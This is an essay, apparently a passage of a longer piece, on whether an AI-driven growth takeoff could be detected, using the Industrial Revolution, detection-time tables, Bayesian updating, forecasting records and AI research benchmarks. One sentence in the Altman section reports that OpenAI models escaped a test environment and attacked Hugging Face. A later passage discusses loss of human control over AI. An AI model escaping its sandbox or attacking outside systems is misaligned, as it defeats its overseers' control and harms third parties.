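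That last number will probably be revised up. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the government's new estimate of third-quarter GDP growth, published on 25 November, was an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, notes that this was 0.9 points above the first estimate, made weeks earlier. If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses, and people worked no more hours than the bureau estimated, productivity would have risen by about 2.4 percent over the year.

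The official data so far support the sceptics. The tracker run by Brynjolfsson's own lab also rated productivity as neutral in July. One figure fits Nordhaus's third test. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been falling slowly for decades.

A growth rate of 2.7 percent would not have settled the dispute even if it had not been revised. If shocks are permanent and yearly noise is roughly 1 percentage point, as in the 1990s, confirming a rise from 1.4 to 2.7 percent takes (1.96 × 1 / 1.3)², or about 2.3 years. The smaller rise since 2019, from 1.5 to 2.1 percent, would take about 11 years to confirm, and only six and a half had passed by mid-2026.

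### How large a change would be obvious?

The same formula also applies to the growth of the whole economy. Suppose American GDP has been growing by 2 percent a year, with year-to-year noise of 2 percentage points, and AI suddenly raises the growth rate. The table assumes that shocks are permanent. Its last column requires that an observer have an 80 percent chance of passing the test, rather than 50 percent.

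| New growth rate, % a year | Rise, points | Years to confirm, even chance | Years to confirm, 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 61 | 126 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 31 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A rise in annual economic growth from 2 to 3 percent would be a historic achievement, shortening the time the economy takes to double from 35 years to 23. Yet economists would need about 15 years to be confident that it had happened, or about 6 if shocks faded at once. A jump from 2 to 10 percent would be clear in the first annual figure. The time needed to detect a change falls with the square of its size, so this jump, which is eight times as large, would take a sixty-fourth of the time to detect.

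A single year of moderately faster growth can still mislead. American GDP grew by about 6 percent in 2021, 4 points above the assumed trend and just enough to pass the test. But it had shrunk by about 2 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, and most of the growth was recovery. Growth of 10 percent would be hard to explain as recovery, particularly if no recession had come first.

Growth might also rise gradually, as it did in Britain. If it started at 2 percent and rose by half a percentage point every year, an observer who knew the old rate and the year the change began would pass the test after six years. By then growth would be 5 percent a year.

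## What the historical case does and does not show about an AI takeoff

If AI began to raise American growth by a percentage point or two today, economists might not be able to confirm it from the national accounts for years. The classical economists missed one shift to faster growth, so today's economists could be missing another. This is a reason to distrust the lack of a visible acceleration as evidence against an AI takeoff, but it is not evidence that a takeoff has begun.

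### How much it means to find nothing

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how large the difference is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI has already started a lasting change in growth. They check output, productivity and wages, and find no sign of it. If a change had begun, they would have had an 80 percent chance of finding nothing, because such changes show up late. If none had begun, the chance would have been 95 percent, which allows for an occasional false alarm. The revised probability is

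(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.92, or about 17 percent.

The search has hardly changed their mind. Someone who had never heard of the Industrial Revolution might assume that such a search would detect a new growth regime nine times out of ten. Finding nothing would then lower their probability of a change from 20 percent to under 3 percent. The historical case justifies staying near 17 percent instead.

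The historical case cannot justify putting the probability of a takeoff above 20 percent. Finding no signs of a takeoff is at least as likely when none has happened as when one has, so it can never count as evidence for one. Experts missed the Industrial Revolution, but they also saw no revolution in the centuries when none was happening.

The 80 percent figure depends on the size of the change. The table repeats the calculation for an economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year, with yearly noise of 2 percentage points and permanent shocks. Each calculation starts with a 20 percent chance that growth has risen by the amount shown, and the table gives the chance that remains if the usual statistical test never detects a rise.

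| Supposed rise in annual growth | Probability after one year without a sign | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19% | 18% |
| 2 points | 18% | 13% |
| 3 points | 15% | 6% |
| 8 points | 0.5% | almost 0% |

A single year of ordinary GDP growth is therefore strong evidence against an economic explosion that has already reached GDP, but almost no evidence for or against a change as small as Britain's, which was less than one percentage point.

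The starting figure of 20 percent is only an illustration, and history offers little help in choosing a better one, because there have been too few transitions like the Industrial Revolution to calculate how often they happen. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) takes no position on its own question but explains why the answer matters. If economic history is a series of separate growth modes, as the economist Robin Hanson has proposed, a new and much faster one might begin. If growth has instead been speeding up more or less continuously for thousands of years, the Industrial Revolution was roughly on trend, and a forecaster would extrapolate differently.

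### Revolutions announced too often

People also make the opposite mistake of declaring a revolution too readily. Coleman recalls that by the 1950s engineers and science writers were talking about a "second industrial revolution" that factory automation had started or was about to start. In the 1960s British politicians promised another in the "white heat" of new technology. Historians had meanwhile applied the term to so many earlier periods, going back to the Bronze Age, that Coleman thought it was losing its meaning.

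Slate's *The World Economic Forum Is Wrong* (2016) traces the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" back to 1940, 76 years before the World Economic Forum made it the theme of its Davos meeting. The table compares the announcements Slate found with the US productivity growth that followed.

| Year | What was supposed to bring the revolution | American productivity growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
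| 1940 | Modern communications | Peaked in the 1950s, slowed sharply in the early 1970s |
| 1948 | Atomic energy and supersonic flight | The same |
| 1955 | Electronics | The same |
| 1970s | Computers, then atomic energy | Slow until 1995 |
| 1984 | Information | Slow until 1995, then fast for less than a decade |
| 2016 | AI, nanotechnology, self-driving vehicles and more | Slightly faster since 2019, but only equal to the average since 1947 |

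Most of these announcements were right that an important technology was arriving. The first three came shortly before or during the best years for American productivity. But none was followed by a lasting jump in growth like the one that began in nineteenth-century Britain. Moll, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, finds "sparse evidence" of the latest announced revolution and argues that the idea serves the interests of social and economic elites.

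All six announcements failed, but this record exaggerates the problem because Slate was collecting examples of an empty slogan and had no reason to look for announcements that came true. In the 1830s, the Frenchman Blanqui and the Belgian Briavoinne correctly announced an industrial revolution, but they had decades of British growth to look back on.

People announce industrial revolutions whether or not one is happening, so an announcement is weak evidence. Suppose somebody prominent is certain to proclaim a revolution if one has begun, and 95 percent likely to do so if it hasn't. Hearing the proclamation should then raise a probability of 20 percent only to 21. Still, some announcements are more than marketing. Arthur Young had no spinning machines to sell when he reported a revolution in the wool trade in 1788. The blog Soft Machines, which adds nanotechnology and synthetic biology to the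 list of false alarms, therefore goes too far in saying that announcing a new industrial revolution "can only be marketing".

### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant that AI had begun to speed up scientific work, including research on AI itself, which would lead to still better AI. He did not expect it to feel like a revolution. People would still love their families and swim in lakes, and they would be amazed by each new ability, get used to it, and ask for the next.

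In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports the remark alongside the news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He said a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

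Altman's claim is hard to test if a takeoff is supposed to feel normal, because an ordinary life is then no evidence against it. It resembles Mill's belief that Britain was always on the verge of a stationary state that kept moving further away. Altman also argued that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true at every point on the curve. If something doubles every year, it will be 32 times larger in five years, and five years ago it was about 3 percent of its current size. Because this pattern is the same at any date, it cannot show that a takeoff began in 2025. Showing that would require a rise in the growth rate itself.

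Altman did make some claims that people could check. He expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" to arrive in 2026, and they did. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. What these systems can do doesn't settle whether they have started a new growth regime, and the same was true of cotton machinery.

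### What has changed since 1800

The most obvious difference between an AI takeoff and the Industrial Revolution is speed. The British cotton industry took decades to transform, while AI researchers compare models released a few months apart. Faster change is easier to detect, but official statistics have not kept pace. American statisticians needed about three years to arrive at a reasonable figure for productivity growth in 1996. If AI changed the economy within months, people would have to decide what to do before they had reliable figures.

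Far more people are also looking for signs of a transformation. In 1815 nobody published a growth rate for Britain, whereas a university laboratory now scores twelve economic indicators for signs of an AI transformation. Most people have not been looking so closely. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" after its writer barely needed to think about it during a few weeks off work in New England. The essay contrasts this with the Industrial Revolution, which gave ordinary people cheaper clothes and cooking ware. But cotton cloth took decades to become cheap, and real wages were flat for much of that time. A visitor to southern England in 1800 might also have concluded that industrialization barely affected everyday life.

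The third difference is that people named the event, the singularity, in advance, whereas Toynbee popularized the term "Industrial Revolution" afterward. However, they use the name for several different events. Nordhaus uses it to mean economic growth above 20 percent a year. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects a break so sharp that progress becomes impossible to predict, Jackson looks for machines with goals of their own, and Altman expects a gradual change under human control. They could agree on every fact about AI in 2026 and still disagree about whether the singularity had arrived.

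### Theories that leave no room for it

More data and more observers do not help much if the observers hold a theory that already rules out the event. Ricardo could explain a boom in cotton without expecting growth to escape the limits of the land. If an economist would deny that a new growth regime had begun whatever the evidence, the denial is equally likely whether or not one has begun, so by Bayes's rule the probability stays at 20 percent. It helps to ask what an expert would expect to see in a real takeoff before giving weight to that expert's doubts.

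Some modern estimates of how much AI can raise growth are low. Economists usually calculate them by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI can usefully do by the average cost saving on that work. If AI cuts costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, the result is a one-time productivity gain of 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 and concluded that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years.

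The multiplication is correct, but it takes both numbers as given. It does not account for how many more tasks AI will learn to do, or for what happens if AI speeds up the research that produces better technology. Acemoglu left out revolutionary effects on science because he thought large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years, and his low estimate follows largely from that judgement. He may yet prove right about productivity, since a proof about fluid flow does not make a factory more efficient. Ricardo's conclusion had likewise depended on a judgement, made in a footnote, that improvements in farming would come too slowly.

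Nordhaus's model is less vulnerable to this criticism because it can produce either result, depending on how easily computers replace other inputs. An economist using it can therefore say which evidence would change the forecast.

The same question applies to people who expect a takeoff. If they interpret slow growth as a sign that firms have not yet adopted AI, and fast growth as a sign that the takeoff has arrived, no growth figure could count against their view.

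### How slowly new technology spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, think AI will change the economy about as gradually as electricity did. They say that this view "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *AI Normal Technology*, 2025). In slides on the essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

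Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A better model does not by itself change how a hospital works, for example, or lead a regulator to approve a drug. They make this argument without assuming that AI will stop improving. They also think people should keep some of these limits in place. They accept that their framework might eventually need revision, but say this is too far ahead to prepare for.

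The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from a slow start, since a technology that spreads gradually at first may still differ from earlier technologies in other ways. The Industrial Revolution supports this objection. Machines spread slowly through the British economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the country still entered a new growth regime. Slow adoption of AI by firms is therefore better evidence of when its effects will appear than of how large they will eventually be.

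Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, made a similar argument about timing in 2024, using steam as his example. An astute observer of Newcomen's engine in 1712 might have predicted that engines would power factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. The prediction would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumping but not turning a mill. It also burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines, and it was far too heavy to put on wheels. Engines took more than fifty years to become widely used in factories and about a hundred to be used for transport.

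In the meantime, some of the evidence was misleading. Anyone who judged steam by the number of horses would have thought it was failing, because railways increased the demand for horses to carry goods from the station to the farm. An American census report of 1860 remarked on the "extraordinary increase" in the number of horses.

Crawford expects AI to take decades too, though he thinks sustained growth above 10 percent a year is eventually possible. Critics replied that earlier machines took time to have an effect because people had to redesign factories around them, while a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself. The speed also depends on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. An illustrator may spend years learning to use new software, but a customer who no longer needs an illustrator can switch to AI in an evening. If AI mostly replaces people, the history of steam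 engines and electric motors is a poor guide to how long the change will take.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the "point of no return", the time after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the loss of control, but he sees no reason why they should arrive together. To speed up the whole economy, companies would need AI that is cheaper than workers, and would then have to design products and build factories. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most work, but it might still give one political faction a decisive advantage.

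His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output had not clearly departed from its earlier trend. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and the Aztecs knew without economic statistics that something decisive had happened.

One critic replied that anyone who looked at the leading countries instead of the whole world could have seen the signs. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries, which was extraordinarily fast for the time. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. This does not undermine his more general point, which depends on how long factories take to build, not on what happened in 1700. If he is right, it could be too late to act by the time GDP clearly rises.

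### Forecasters since 2025

Ricardo's generation recognized the machines but missed what they would do to growth. So far, many of today's forecasters have made nearly the opposite error by underestimating how fast the technology itself would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

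| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
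| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

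Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends. The productivity forecasters of the 1990s had moved their estimates gradually for the same reason. He also underestimated gains that started from small numbers. On an exponential trend, a move from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, but he had treated it like one from 10 to 12.

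Other forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an earlier survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent. The result was 40.7. The median was also close on several other tests, though it was 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Todd's title therefore overstates how general the failure was. The largest misses he lists are in mathematics, and he thinks his own forecast of AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

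Most forecasters correctly predicted that GDP and employment would look normal by now, including Todd, who expected faster progress than most. This is some evidence that people can see AI improving quickly without imagining economic effects that aren't there. But the evidence is weak because the question was easy. "No large change yet" would have been the correct forecast of British GDP in almost any year before 1830.

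### Watching the research itself

If a takeoff happens because AI speeds up AI research, the first signs should appear in that research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. Each model was given eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. This second AI was the same for every model, so programming skill did not affect the score. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

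Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions as the models, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing and a model matched it after 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. The best of the twenty models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. This estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

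The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and then began to double every three months, which raised its growth from 1.8-fold to 16-fold a year. Jaffe and Sherburn published their results within a year of this apparent acceleration, while economists took four years to accept the productivity speed-up of 1995.

But the same experiments show no acceleration when the models are judged by the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time. On that measure they improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. When an expert has spent 40 hours on a problem, the last few hours usually bring only small improvements, so a model with slightly better ideas can reach the same score in far less time. Steady progress in results could then look like a sudden acceleration in time saved. The choice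 of measure matters a great deal for forecasting how soon AI research will speed up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent.

Their tasks also leave out an important part of research, because people had already chosen the problems and made sure the results were quick to check. Models seem weaker at deciding what to study. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with human researchers' published papers in the same fields. The agents fell well short, mainly because they could identify a promising direction but not turn it into the specific approaches that people later used. This test partly rewards agreement with humans, so an agent with better but more unusual ideas could also lose points. *Can AI Out-Research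 My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar gap in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

TasteVal is in some ways like the customs records for raw cotton. Both measure something close to the source of the change, and both showed a sharp upturn long before any national total did. But TasteVal shares the records' weakness, because we cannot yet tell from it how much of AI research, let alone the rest of the economy, depends on the skill it measures.
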